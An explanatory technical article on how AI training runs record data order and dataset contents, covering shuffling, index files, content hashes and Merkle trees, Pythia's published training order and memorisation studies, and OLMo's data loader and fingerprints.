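# Data order logs and hashed dataset manifests for AI training runs

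## What a record of training data contains

A data order log is any record that can be used to determine which training examples were in the batch at each training step. Developers keep these logs mainly to resume a run after a crash or to repeat part of it. A hashed manifest is a list of short digests, one for each item in a training set. Someone with a copy of an item can use the list to check whether that same item was in the set. A manifest is useful when the text or images are too large to store twice, or when copyright, privacy or commercial secrecy prevents their publication.

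Data order logs and hashed manifests matter mainly because the training data cannot be read off the finished model. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training changes them a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting the next word or part of a word. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), from Germany's federal office for information security, starts from the premise that the final weights support no reliable conclusions about the training process. Anyone who later wants to know what happened during training therefore depends on a record, and what that record must contain depends on how a document reaches the model.

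### From document to weight update

Training data starts as documents, such as web pages, books and code files. A program called a tokenizer converts each document into a sequence of tokens, the words and parts of words that the model takes as input and predicts. Each training example has a fixed length, but documents vary in length, so the data loader, the program that feeds the training run, joins short documents and cuts long ones.

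*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model from the company Gensyn and its collection of 332.2 million documents, which average 1,356 tokens each. The loader joins the documents end to end, with a separator token after each, and cuts the stream into examples of 4,097 tokens. The model reads the first 4,096 tokens of each example, and the extra token is the one it must predict after reading the last of these. An average example therefore holds about three documents. An example made up of short, 400-token web pages holds ten and the start of an eleventh. The science and mathematics documents in the collection average 6,743 tokens, and a document of that length always falls across at least two examples.

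Joining and slicing cuts more documents than necessary. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy case with examples of 8 tokens and five documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens. Laid end to end, the documents fill three examples and most of a fourth, and the boundaries cut the first three documents. The paper proposes packing instead, which cuts only documents longer than an example and then fits the pieces together by length. The 14-token document is split into pieces of 8 and 6 tokens, the 2-token document joins the 6-token piece, the 3-token document joins the 5-token one, and the 7-token document gets one token of padding. This still makes four examples but cuts one document instead of three. On a web collection of roughly a billion documents, packing added only 6,253 examples to about 260 million.

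The method matters for record-keeping because it determines which documents end up side by side. Joining leaves a document next to whatever came before and after it in the stream, while packing places it according to the lengths of all the other documents in the file. The model reads across the boundary between two documents unless the developer masks one from the other, so a document's neighbours are also part of what the model learned from. OLMo-core's *Datasets and Data loading*, the guide to the software behind the OLMo models, lists further methods, such as padding every document to full length or interleaving chunks of several documents within one example. The software also lets a developer who packs documents discard the excess tokens of an overlong one, in which case a manifest would list a document even though the model saw only its beginning.

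The loader then shuffles the data, and some loaders do this twice. Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large models, keeps three arrays of numbers. The first lists the documents in shuffled order, with an entry for each time the run will use a document. The second divides that list into training examples, recording the document and token at which each example starts. The third shuffles the examples. NVIDIA's *datasets package* illustrates the arrays with five documents, numbered 5 to 9, three passes over the data, and examples of 1,024 tokens. The table below, derived from this illustration, shows the contents of the first five examples. Its last column assumes batches of two. A batch is the set of examples that the model processes together for one update of its weights, or one step.

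| Example | Contents | Place in shuffled order | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | first 1,024 tokens of document 8 | 2nd | 1 |
| 1 | last 512 tokens of document 8, then the first 512 of document 8 again | 5th | 3 |
| 2 | last 1,024 tokens of document 8 | 3rd | 2 |
| 3 | documents 9, 6 and 7 whole, then the first 300 tokens of document 5 | 10th | 5 |
| 4 | last 1,000 tokens of document 5, then the first 24 of document 8 | 1st | 1 |

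The batch at step 1 contains the end of document 5, and the batch at step 5 contains its beginning. Example 1 contains two consecutive copies of document 8, because the loader shuffles the three passes together and these copies happened to land side by side. Finding out which documents shaped a given update therefore requires one mapping from the step to its examples and a second from each example to its documents, with the token positions. Example numbers alone do not identify the documents without a record of where the text was cut into examples. Some software routinely saves data from which the second mapping can be built. For example, OLMo-core's *data.utils* includes a function that saves to disk the start and end position of every document in a tokenized file.

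The first mapping is complicated in a real run. OPEN-1B's batch grew from 768 examples to 1,152 and then 2,304, so dividing an example's number by a constant does not give its step. The training program skipped the weight update at ten of the 80,957 steps because the gradient (the correction it computes for the weights) was abnormally large. The run took seven segments, each after the first starting from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), and some steps ran twice. It ended after 0.89 of a pass over the data, which implies that about 37 million documents in the collection never reached the model. A manifest of the collection would still list those documents, so identifying them requires an order log.

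### Three ways to keep the order

The method that needs the least storage is to save almost nothing and recompute the data order. A computer shuffles data with a pseudorandom generator, which produces the same shuffle whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. OPEN-1B's loader uses the seed 42 and the list of data files to determine which source supplies the next document, the order of the files within each source, and the order of the documents within each file. The loader in MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)* computes the record for any step directly from the seed, the shard and the step number, so a restart needs only the last step reached.

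Recomputing the order works only if the code behaves as it did the first time. Donaghy and colleagues point out that with conventional loaders, the batches change when the number of parallel workers changes. Their loader fixes one global sequence before distributing the examples to the processors. They also had to avoid Python's built-in hash of a source's name, which can differ between processes. The random number generator can change too. NumPy is a widely used Python library for numerical work, and its *Compatibility policy* guarantees the same stream of random numbers only on the same build, in the same environment and on the same machine, and allows later releases to change the stream. The library's low-level generators have firmer guarantees, and its developers have frozen an older interface altogether. A seed is therefore a weak record unless the developer archives the code and library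 versions with it. The data files must also stay the same, because adding or removing one document generally changes the order of the whole file, even with the same seed.

A developer can instead store the shuffled list. This takes Megatron's users little extra work because, as NVIDIA's *Data Loading at Scale* explains, one process builds the three arrays at the start and saves them as files for the others to read. Hugging Face's *This data is from 13B-en training* is a download page with the shuffled index files from one such run. Anyone who has the list can see the order without relying on the generator to reproduce it. But the numbers in the list are positions in particular data files, and if someone has since removed duplicates from those files or tokenized them again, the same numbers lead to the wrong text without any error message. For the 13B-en run, the page gives the dataset's location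 as a path on a computing cluster, so an outsider gets the order but not the data. The list is also made before training, so it does not show whether engineers later skipped a stretch of data or changed the batch size.

The remaining option is to record each batch as the run consumes it. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, did this to delete examples from a model after training. For every microbatch (the part of a batch that a processor handles at one time), the system writes a 32-byte entry with the random seed, the learning rate, the step number, a few integrity checks and a short tag for the examples. A separate manifest holds the full list of example identifiers, so the complete record takes more than 32 bytes per microbatch. The record was enough to replay the run exactly from a checkpoint, with the same examples in the same order. On a model with 2.8 billion parameters, Abdullah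 X blanked out a random 5% of the examples and replayed the run. The result matched a separately executed reference run in all 2,775,208,960 values.

A log of this kind remains usable when the loader changes, because nobody has to recompute the order. If it covers restarts and skipped updates, it shows what happened, not just what the developer intended. Its drawback is that nobody can add it to a finished run. Exact replay also required the same software and the same kind of processor, and the deleted examples had to leave blanks in their places. When Abdullah X closed the gaps and repacked the remaining examples, the weights differed in all four deletion tests on a smaller model.

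### Content hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

Each of these records is a list of pointers to text, which is of little use if the text can change unnoticed. Content hashes make such changes detectable. A cryptographic hash function turns any string of bytes into a digest of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256. The same bytes always give the same digest, changing one character gives a completely different one, and there is no known practical way to recover the input from a digest or to find two inputs with the same digest. In Berghoff's scheme, the developer keeps a numbered list with the hash of every training item, along with the order in which the run used those numbers, so any later change to the text behind a number can be detected. For OPEN-1B's 332.2 million documents, the list of hashes would take about 10.6 gigabytes, compared with 1.8 terabytes for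 the tokens at four bytes each.

A developer can also publish a digest and keep the data private. The digest is then a commitment, which fixes the hidden value now so that the developer can reveal it later and others can check it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds a random number to the value before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider who can guess the value could hash the guess and compare the digests. A commitment cannot show what the value was before the digest was published. Someone must also vouch for it, so Berghoff requires a digital signature on the digest.

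To commit to a whole dataset and still be able to reveal one document at a time, developers use a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes with a single digest, the root, at the top. With four documents A, B, C and D, a hash function H, and + for writing two digests one after the other, the tree is:

```
              root = H(P + Q)
      P = H(a + b)        Q = H(c + d)
  a = H(A)   b = H(B)   c = H(C)   d = H(D)
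```

If the developer has published the root and wants to prove that C was in the set, it hands over C and two digests, d and P. The checker hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get Q, combines P with Q, and compares the result with the published root. This membership proof needs one sibling digest for each level of the tree, and doubling the dataset adds only one level. A billion documents fit in a tree of 30 levels, since 2 to the power of 30 is about 1.07 billion. The proof therefore takes 30 digests of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes, plus a few bytes to indicate left and right. The full list of digests would take 32 gigabytes.

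When a level of the tree has an odd number of nodes, Xu and colleagues duplicate the last one. Under that rule, the list A, B, C has the same root as the list A, B, C, C, so a developer whose data contain repeats should commit to the number of items as well as the root.

The same tools can protect an order log. Xu and colleagues propose a ledger with an entry for each training step, containing the identifiers of the documents in the batch and a commitment to the weights. Each entry is hashed with the previous entry's digest, so changing one entry changes every digest after it. Once the last digest is public, nobody can rewrite the history unnoticed. A developer could still have written a false history from the start, and Xu and colleagues state that the ledger establishes the integrity of the record but does not prove that anyone carried out the training correctly. The ledger's dataset root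 also covers document identifiers, and if those are only serial numbers, the text can change while the root stays the same. Berghoff's numbered list of hashes closes this gap, and the scheme checks whether the history is true by redoing some or all of the training steps. Berghoff warns that even a successful check shows only which data went in, so harmful data would pass as easily as clean data.

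### What an exact hash can confirm

Anyone who has a document and a trusted manifest can use a hash to determine whether that exact document was in the dataset and whether anyone has altered it since. The document cannot be reconstructed from its hash, so if the original is lost, the hash can only be used to check whether copies found elsewhere match it.

A digest can only be used to find exact copies of a text. If a web page is fetched again a week later with a new date in the footer, its new digest is unrelated to the old one, and one extra space has the same effect. In the OPEN-1B run, no document was used twice, but Donaghy and colleagues did not remove near-duplicates shared by two of their web collections, so the model may well have been trained on much the same page twice under different digests. Matching also depends on what was hashed. The hash of a whole page does not help find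 a test question copied into the middle of it. If the developer hashed training examples instead, the hash changes whenever a document gets new neighbours. A missing digest is therefore weak evidence that a text was absent from the data. Proving that even one exact string was not in the set requires either the full list of digests or a tree with its leaves sorted by digest, which lets the developer show the two adjacent entries that the missing one would fall between.

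Any record of this kind raises four questions. The first is whether it covers the order of the data, the contents or both, and whether it does so at the level of the document or of the training example. The second is whether only the developer can check it, or also an outsider who has neither the data nor a cluster of processors. The third is how much storage it needs, how much it slows training, and how much discipline it takes to keep old files and code intact. The fourth is what it reveals to a competitor, a litigant or the public about the sources the developer used and in what proportions.

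## Pythia and its published order of training data

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to answer these questions about a whole family of models. The research group EleutherAI did so in 2023 with Pythia, a set of language models that it built for research on how training works. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. All eight models in each set saw the same examples in the same order, so one log covers eight runs.

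### What EleutherAI released

Each step used a batch of 1,024 examples of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and each run took 143,000 steps, for a total of 299,892,736,000 tokens. The full Pile has 334 billion tokens, so runs on it left out about a tenth. The deduplicated copy has 207 billion, so runs on it went through the data about one and a half times. Biderman and colleagues urge anyone studying the effect of the data to count from the rebuilt batches, because counts from either dataset would be wrong.

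EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints of each model: one before training began, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that. A researcher can therefore load the same model from shortly before and shortly after it trained on any text in the log.

EleutherAI published the training order in several forms. It released the tokenised documents with the training code and the seed, 1234, so that the loader can recompute the shuffle. It also released preshuffled files, which hold the finished examples in training order, and a script called the batch viewer, which writes out the batches for any range of steps. According to a copy of the project's instructions in the software directory Ecosyste.ms, merging the tokenised files takes more than a day but no more than 5 gigabytes of memory. An outsider can do this without a computing cluster, but needs a large disk.

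A later EleutherAI project, *Pile Preshuffled Seeds*, stores index maps for ten different orders of the Pile. Pythia's training library uses Megatron's dataset code, so the maps for each order are the three arrays that Megatron's loader builds. The document list takes 842 megabytes, the list of where each example starts takes 1.3 gigabytes, and the shuffle takes 649 megabytes. The total for each order is about 2.8 gigabytes, which is small compared with the text. The file names specify 147,164,160 examples, but 143,000 training steps use only 146,432,000, so the maps continue for at least 715 steps after the end of training.

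### Replaying the end of a run

Biderman and colleagues used the log to repeat part of a training run with one change. They restarted four of the deduplicated models from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens (about 10,000 steps) before the end and trained them on the same batches in the same order, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also did this over the last 63 billion tokens. They then tested the models on WinoBias, which measures whether a model matches pronouns to occupations by stereotype. Stereotyped answers became less common at every size, and the largest of the four models, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. Earlier research had suggested that data order can affect bias, so if the order had also changed, nobody could have attributed the difference to the pronouns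 alone.

Outsiders cannot repeat this experiment with the log and weights alone, because a restart also needs the optimiser state, which holds running averages for each weight. According to its instructions, EleutherAI offers this state for download only for the last step and provides other steps on request. Pythia Paths, an unsigned online note from 2026, reports that many of the other states are now public. It adds that exact continuation remains unproven until someone replays a single step and gets the same weights. Abdullah X carried out this kind of check for a whole run.

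The log also let researchers count how often a term had appeared in a model's training data by a given checkpoint. Biderman and colleagues did this for the numbers in arithmetic problems and the names in trivia questions. After step 65,000, accuracy began to correlate positively with these counts, mainly in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. Frequency may not be the cause, since questions with frequent terms may also be easier for other reasons.

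### Does the training step affect memorisation?

Biderman and colleagues expected models to memorise late examples more than early ones, because a model has less time to absorb them into its general knowledge. If so, a developer could protect sensitive text by choosing where in the run to put it. To test this, the researchers gave the 12-billion-parameter models the first 32 tokens of each training example and counted the example as memorised if the model produced the next 32 tokens exactly.

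Biderman and colleagues then counted the memorised examples in each batch of 512 and compared the counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a constant rate. If the average is λ memorised examples per batch, a batch contains exactly k with probability λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!. The counts fitted this distribution very closely, both with and without near-duplicates in the data. The researchers concluded that order has little effect on memorisation.

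The evidence is a quantile-quantile plot, which sorts the batches by count and compares them with the counts a Poisson distribution predicts. This is a weak test for a gradual trend because the plot doesn't depend on the order of the batches in time, so a trend can appear only as extra spread. Suppose the average rose steadily from 4 memorised examples per batch at the start of training to 6 at the end. The standard deviation of the counts would be 2.31, compared with 2.24 at a constant rate of 5, a difference few readers would notice on a plot.

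Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used the same log for a more sensitive test. They define memorisation as the difference between how well a model predicts an example and how well it would have predicted that example without training on it. Nobody can observe the second quantity, because there is no copy of the model that skipped only that example. Lesci and colleagues estimated it with difference-in-differences, a method from economics that compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. Here, the treatment is training on an example at its logged step. The untreated group is 2,000 examples from the Pile's validation set, which EleutherAI kept out of training. The estimator is:

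```
M(g, c) = [L(g, c) − L(g, g−1)] − [L(held out, c) − L(held out, g−1)]
```

L(g, c) is the average log-likelihood that the model at checkpoint c gives to the examples of step g, and g−1 is the last checkpoint before the model trained on them. The log-likelihood of an example adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token. It is negative, and it rises towards zero as the predictions improve. The following figures are invented to show the calculation:

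| Examples | Before step g | At checkpoint c | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on at step g | −5,000 | −4,860 | 140 |
| Held out | −5,050 | −4,950 | 100 |

The held-out examples gained 100 points only because the model improved in general. The trained examples gained 140, and the extra 40 points are memorisation. Simply comparing the two groups at checkpoint c would have put memorisation at 90 points, because the trained examples were already 50 points easier before the model saw them.

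The estimate is valid if both groups would have improved equally without the treatment, and if an example has no effect before its logged step. An earlier duplicate in the run or a mistake in the log would violate the second condition. Lesci and colleagues therefore used the deduplicated models and left out the 2.8-billion-parameter one after finding a possible mismatch between its checkpoints and the logged order.

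Running every example through every checkpoint would have taken too much compute, so the study used a sample. It grouped the training steps into stretches of 1,000 to match the checkpoints, picked ten batches at random from each stretch, and took ten examples from each batch, for a total of 14,300 over the whole run. The main analysis covers the first pass over the data, up to step 95,000, for six models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

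The values of M for every training step and checkpoint form a memorisation profile. All the profiles show some memorisation right after training on an example, and this immediate effect is larger early in the run than late. The effect follows the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights and falls over most of the run. Memorisation of the example then fades and levels off after about 25,000 further steps. Larger models memorised more and kept it longer, while the 70-million-parameter model retained nothing measurable. At the end of the pass, memorisation was strongest for the most recent examples, and for many earlier stretches it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

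The profiles are similar enough across sizes that the 410-million-parameter model's profile is a good guide to the 12-billion-parameter model's. The profiles of the two smallest models are poorer guides, perhaps because their training was unstable. According to Pythia Paths, the 6.9-billion and 12-billion-parameter models started from a different kind of random initialisation than the smaller ones, which weakens the comparison.

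Lesci and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate makes each batch affect the model strongly but also lets later batches overwrite that effect, while small updates near the end of training have weaker effects that last. The Pythia runs cannot confirm this explanation because they all used the same kind of decreasing learning rate schedule, so an example's position and its learning rate always changed together. Separating the two would require runs with the same data order but a different schedule.

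### Why the two studies disagree

Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different measures of memorisation and different statistics. The measure does matter. In the invented example above, a gain of 40 points over 2,048 tokens makes each token about 2% more probable on average. A change of that size shows up in the log-likelihood, but it will rarely turn a wrong guess into a right one, let alone produce 32 right guesses in a row. Lesci and colleagues found the same pattern with cruder measures. When they scored only whether the model's top guess for each token was correct, most of the immediate memorisation in the 410-million-parameter model disappeared.

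Exact reproduction also counts text that a model could have completed without training on that example, such as a simple or repetitive string. Biderman and colleagues did not subtract a baseline for such text. Its position in the training order should make little difference to whether the model reproduces it, so including it would hide part of any trend. Because of this and the insensitivity of the plot, their result is weak evidence against an effect of order. It is still useful evidence about verbatim copying in the finished model, which is what matters most in a privacy or copyright dispute.

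Both papers recommend placing early in the training order any text that a model should not memorise. Lesci and colleagues recommend this so that the model has time to forget the text. Biderman and colleagues doubt that the position reduces memorisation, but recommend it so that the developer can discover any memorisation before paying for the rest of the run.

### Training on a different order

The original Pythia models within each set share one data order, so they cannot show the effect of a different order. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 models trained on the standard Pile, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed changed both the data order and the random initial weights. It also changed the examples themselves, because the loader shuffles the documents before joining and cutting them. The paper therefore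 refers to "batch composition" instead of data order.

The choice of seed made little difference to average test scores. Of the fifty runs, counting the five with the original seed, only two had scores more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were 410-million-parameter models, with seeds 3 and 4, and in both the training loss (the model's prediction error) jumped during the run. Van der Wal and colleagues traced these jumps using statistics of the weights. They did not report which examples came just before each jump, though the published index maps could be used to identify them.

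Individual answers varied much more than average scores, so two models can have nearly the same score and still get different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each model's multiple-choice answers with those of the seed-0 model of the same size, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. From about step 10,000, kappa was around 0.5. If the answers are spread evenly over four options, two models with that kappa give the same answer to about five questions in eight.

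None of this isolates the effect of order. EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* lists six further 160-million-parameter models that would help, three in which only the order changes and three in which only the initial weights change. *PolyPythias* doesn't analyze them separately, so it remains unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the order. According to Pythia Paths, the seed-0 models at the two smallest sizes had trained on the deduplicated Pile, so in those comparisons the data differed as well as the seed.

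### How users misread the log

These studies are only as reliable as their reconstruction of the batches, which has proved difficult even with everything public. In October 2023, prakharg24 (2023) asked in *Batch Viewer*, a discussion on the project's code repository, why the script cuts the data into examples of 2,049 tokens when the models read 2,048. Hailey Schoelkopf of EleutherAI explained that the extra token is there for the model to predict, as in OPEN-1B's examples of 4,097 tokens. Schoelkopf also explained how to find an example in the preshuffled data. If steps, batch items and examples are all numbered from zero, item j of the batch at step k is example k × 1,024 + j, so item 5 at step 40,000 is example 40,960,005.

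A reader who assumed 2,048 tokens would start example n exactly n tokens too early. The error would be a whole example after two steps and about 70 steps of data by the end of the run. Every example would still be readable English, so nothing would look wrong. Another participant in the discussion measured a length of 2,050, and nobody there resolved the difference.

Users found no end-of-document tokens in either the tokenised documents or the preshuffled examples. One of them, Pietro Lesci, first author of the memorisation study, checked a sample of 100,000 and wrote in September 2024 that the Pythia runs had apparently never used the token. Schoelkopf, however, wrote that the token separates each document from the next, and the project's instructions still described the data that way in March 2025. Anyone who follows that description when rebuilding batches from the tokenised documents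 will get examples that don't match those the models saw, because each added token pushes all the later text one place along. Without the tokens, the log also doesn't show where one document ends and another begins inside an example.

It was also unclear which files were already in training order. Schoelkopf advised letting the training code shuffle the tokenised documents, but a user who trained on them saw signs that they had already been shuffled. The guidance conflicts on whether to rebuild these files. The project's instructions recommend downloading them instead of tokenising the Pile again, to preserve the order, but the instructions in the model card for pythia-160m-seed1 are to tokenise the Pile and then apply the index maps, which lead to the wrong text if any document has moved. The dataset card for the maps could also mislead users, because it offers both the standard and the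 deduplicated Pile for use with them, although van der Wal and colleagues used only the standard version.

Ecosyste.ms' *EleutherAI/pythia issues and pull requests* lists a proposed correction to make the batch viewer's documentation "accurately reflect data indexing", and a report that the script cut off the last batch in the requested range. Step numbers are also misleading for three model sizes in the first version of the suite, which EleutherAI later retrained to remove inconsistencies. These models used batches twice as large as the others and took half as many steps, and EleutherAI doubled their checkpoint numbers to match the others by tokens seen. For these models, the checkpoint labeled "step1000" therefore comes from step 500.

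The log also does not include the source of each example. The Pile combines many sources, such as arXiv papers, but EleutherAI did not keep the source labels when it tokenised the text. Anyone studying how the data mixture changed from batch to batch has to match the text back to the original collection.

EleutherAI published a SHA-256 digest for the merged file of tokenised documents, and a user has asked for digests of the preshuffled files as well. These digests can reveal a corrupt download, but they would not have prevented the mistakes above, because a reader can have the right bytes and still cut, number or shuffle them incorrectly. Publishing digests of a few finished batches from different points in the run would be more useful. A reader who used the wrong example length, added separator tokens or shuffled the data twice would get a different digest, and would know before starting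 an experiment that the reconstruction was wrong.

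## OLMo's data loader and the size of an order log

Anyone who wants to use Pythia's log must first work out exactly where each example begins. The open Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, avoid much of this difficulty because their data loader cuts the text into examples before shuffling them. Their training runs are also about twenty times longer than Pythia's. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and a pretraining collection called Dolma 3 Mix, which has 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. Both models trained on examples of 8,192 tokens.

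### From a seed to a batch

The loader treats the tokenised files as one long row of examples. It cuts each file into consecutive stretches of 8,192 tokens, ignores any remainder at the end of the file, and numbers the examples from zero, one file after another. Dolma 3 Mix yields about 724 million examples. As OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.data.data_loader* shows, the loader then prepares each pass over the data, or epoch, as follows:

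1. It adds the epoch number to the seed and starts a pseudorandom generator from the sum.
2. It shuffles the list of example numbers. Unlike in the extra Pythia runs, a new seed changes only the order of the examples, not their contents.
3. It saves the shuffled list to disk as a row of 4-byte integers. This is the index file.
4. It slices the list into batches. Olmo 3 7B used batches of about 4 million tokens, or 512 examples, so the first 512 numbers make up step 1 and the next 512 make up step 2. Numbers at the end that don't fill a batch go unused.
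5. It deals out each batch among the processors in turn, like cards.

Because the loader forms each batch before dividing it among processors, a developer can change the number of processors without changing which examples share a step. Ai2 relied on this in the 32-billion-parameter run, which it moved from 512 to 1,024 processors after about nine and a half days. The loader shuffles using the sum of the seed and the epoch number, so seed 42 in its second epoch produces the same shuffle as seed 43 in its first. Runs with neighbouring seeds are therefore less independent than they look if they go through the data more than once.

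Each checkpoint stores the seed, the epoch, the number of batches and tokens processed so far, the example length, and a short digest of the dataset, which OLMo-core calls a fingerprint. OLMo-core saves the index file outside the checkpoint, in a working directory that defaults to the machine's folder for temporary files. Developers who want to keep the file therefore have to copy it themselves.

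### Which Wikipedia documents had the model seen by step 3,000?

Ai2's OLMoTrace tool uses text search to show that a passage is somewhere in the training data, but connecting a document to a training step requires an order log. For example, finding which Wikipedia documents Olmo 3 7B had trained on by step 3,000 means looking up the first 1,536,000 examples (3,000 batches of 512). Their indices take up the first 6.1 megabytes of the index file.

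Each number in the index file identifies an example's position in a source file. According to OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.data.numpy_dataset*, the loader keeps a table of the range of example numbers that each file covers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a Wikipedia file covers examples 700,000,000 to 700,149,999 and the index contains 700,012,345. Subtracting the start of the range gives 12,345, so the example begins 12,345 × 8,192 = 101,130,240 tokens into that file and runs for 8,192 tokens. A search for Wikipedia examples can skip any number outside the Wikipedia ranges.

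Finding the documents inside that stretch depends on the tokeniser having put end-of-document tokens into the file, because the loader adds no separators. Counting those tokens from the start of the file gives each document's position in it. The loader's labels apply to whole files, so they can show that a document came from Wikipedia but not which article it is. To find the title, a reader must either decode the tokens into text or use a separate index that links documents to their original records.

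Ettinger and colleagues count 2.51 billion tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, about 0.04% of the mix, in 4.24 million documents. An even shuffle would put about 650 examples from these sources into the first 3,000 steps, or about one every five steps. At an average of 592 tokens per document, these examples would contain all or part of about 9,600 documents. Their tokens take up 21 megabytes, so an outsider with the index file could answer the question on a laptop.

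A reader can also use the same records to find when the model trained on a particular document, by looking up the document's example number and searching the index file for it. If the number is at position 1,000,000, counting from zero, dividing by 512 gives 1,953 and a remainder, so the model trained on the document at step 1,954.

All of this requires the tokenised files that the run read. Ai2 publishes them, and Google's training library, MaxText, includes instructions for downloading them. The published documents are not a safe substitute. Ettinger and colleagues describe the released mixes as reconstructions of the data sampled in training, and the mixes list a document in full if even one of its tokens was used.

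Oba, Mizuki and colleagues (2026), an independent team, ran into a related problem in *SwaFlow* when they trained a suite of experimental language models on Dolma 3 Mix. Repeated passages in the web portion are marked for removal, but with no instructions for how to remove them, so the team left them in. The marks affect 14.3% of web documents and 1.63% of their text. Leaving in a single passage shifts all the later text in a file, so a reader who rebuilt the files this way and applied Ai2's index would get the wrong examples.

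### What the fingerprint covers

OLMo-core uses the fingerprint to check, on a restart, that the dataset is still the same. The calculation amounts to this:

```
fingerprint = SHA-256 of:
    the type of dataset
    settings (vocabulary size, special tokens, number format,
              maximum example length)
    for each file, in order: its name and its size in bytes
```

The fingerprint calculation does not include the files' contents. Ai2's files use four bytes for every token, so overwriting a 500-token document with 500 other tokens leaves the file's size unchanged. The fingerprint stays the same, the run restarts without a warning, and the index file now points to text that the model had not seen before the restart. Reordering the documents within a file would also go unnoticed. The calculation also ignores each file's directory, so a file from the wrong folder passes if its name and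 size match.

Missing files and changed tokeniser settings are more common accidents, and the fingerprint detects them well. Checking sizes is much faster than reading the data. Hashing all 23.7 terabytes of tokens at one gigabyte per second would take about six and a half hours. But a developer would need to do it only once, and the digests for Dolma 3 Mix's roughly 950 tokenised files would take up only 30 kilobytes. Oba and colleagues released such a list, with the path, version and checksum of every input file.

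The fingerprint also omits the run's current example length. OLMo-core lets a developer declare a maximum length in advance, which keeps the order stable if the examples grow during training. If the developer hasn't declared one and restarts with examples half as long, the number of examples doubles and the shuffle changes entirely, but the fingerprint still matches. If a software update has changed the fingerprint's version, the loader logs a warning and skips the comparison.

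MaxText computes its own fingerprint from the example length, the number format, the tokeniser's name, and the path and token count of each file. The fingerprint changes if the example length changes, but not if a file's contents change while its token count stays the same.

### Recomputing the order instead of storing it

MaxText can train on Ai2's files without saving an index file. Its source code instead rebuilds the full shuffled list in memory from the seed. The list takes up 5.8 gigabytes, at eight bytes per number. A comment in the code recommends switching to a file on disk, like OLMo-core's, for production runs.

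The order also depends on the number of hosts, the machines that load the data. MaxText gives each host one continuous block of the shuffled list, and each host contributes its share of every batch from its own block. Take twelve examples in the shuffled order 7, 2, 11, 0, 5, 9, 3, 8, 1, 10, 6, 4, with four examples in a batch:

| Step | One host | Two hosts | One host for step 1, then two |
|---|---|---|---|
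| 1 | 7, 2, 11, 0 | 7, 2, 3, 8 | 7, 2, 11, 0 |
| 2 | 5, 9, 3, 8 | 11, 0, 1, 10 | 11, 0, 1, 10 |
| 3 | 1, 10, 6, 4 | 5, 9, 6, 4 | 5, 9, 6, 4 |

In the last column, the model trains on examples 11 and 0 twice and never trains on 3 and 8. OLMo-core would produce the first column with any number of machines. A record of a MaxText run must therefore include the number of hosts and every change to that number.

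MaxText does not reproduce Ai2's order either. Its documentation describes the shuffle as mirroring OLMo-core's, but OLMo-core adds the epoch to the seed, while MaxText hashes the two together. The same seed and files therefore produce different batches in the two programs.

A loader can also compute one position at a time without building a list. For ten examples, a simple formula puts example (7 × i + 3) mod 10 at position i, where "mod 10" means keeping only the last digit. Positions 0 to 9 hold examples 3, 0, 7, 4, 1, 8, 5, 2, 9 and 6, each exactly once, and a reader can work out position 7 without the other nine. Practical loaders use formulas with less predictable results, known as pseudorandom permutations. Levanter is another open training framework, and its guide *Data Loader Design* describes a loader that uses one and is designed to produce the same batches on a cluster of any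 size. Oba and colleagues also use such a permutation, so they never store a shuffled order.

BigScience, the research collaboration behind the 13B-en run, kept the index files that Megatron computed, so anyone who also has the data can use the loader to read the batches in order without training the model. OLMo-core reuses an existing index file if the file's name has the right seed, epoch and number of examples. Otherwise it computes a new one from the seed, so the seed is a backup if someone loses the file.

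### How much space each record takes

The published figures for Olmo 3 are enough to calculate the size of each kind of record for one full pass over Dolma 3 Mix:

| Record | Calculation | Size | Fraction of the tokens' size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and epoch | two small numbers | under 20 bytes | almost nothing |
| Index file | 724 million × 4 bytes | 2.9 GB | 1/8,192 |
| Hash of each example | 724 million × 32 bytes | 23.2 GB | 1/1,024 |
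| Hash of each document | 3.87 billion × 32 bytes | 124 GB | about 1/190 |
| All the tokens | 5.93 trillion × 4 bytes | 23.7 TB | 1 |

If an example has L tokens of t bytes each, a record of b bytes per example takes b / (t × L) as much space as the tokens. With four bytes for both the index number and the token, this is 1/L, so doubling the length of the examples halves the index file. Pythia's index maps take 2.8 gigabytes, almost as much as Olmo's index file, for a run with a twentieth of the tokens. This is because Pythia's examples are a quarter as long, and Megatron needs two more arrays to shuffle documents before cutting them.

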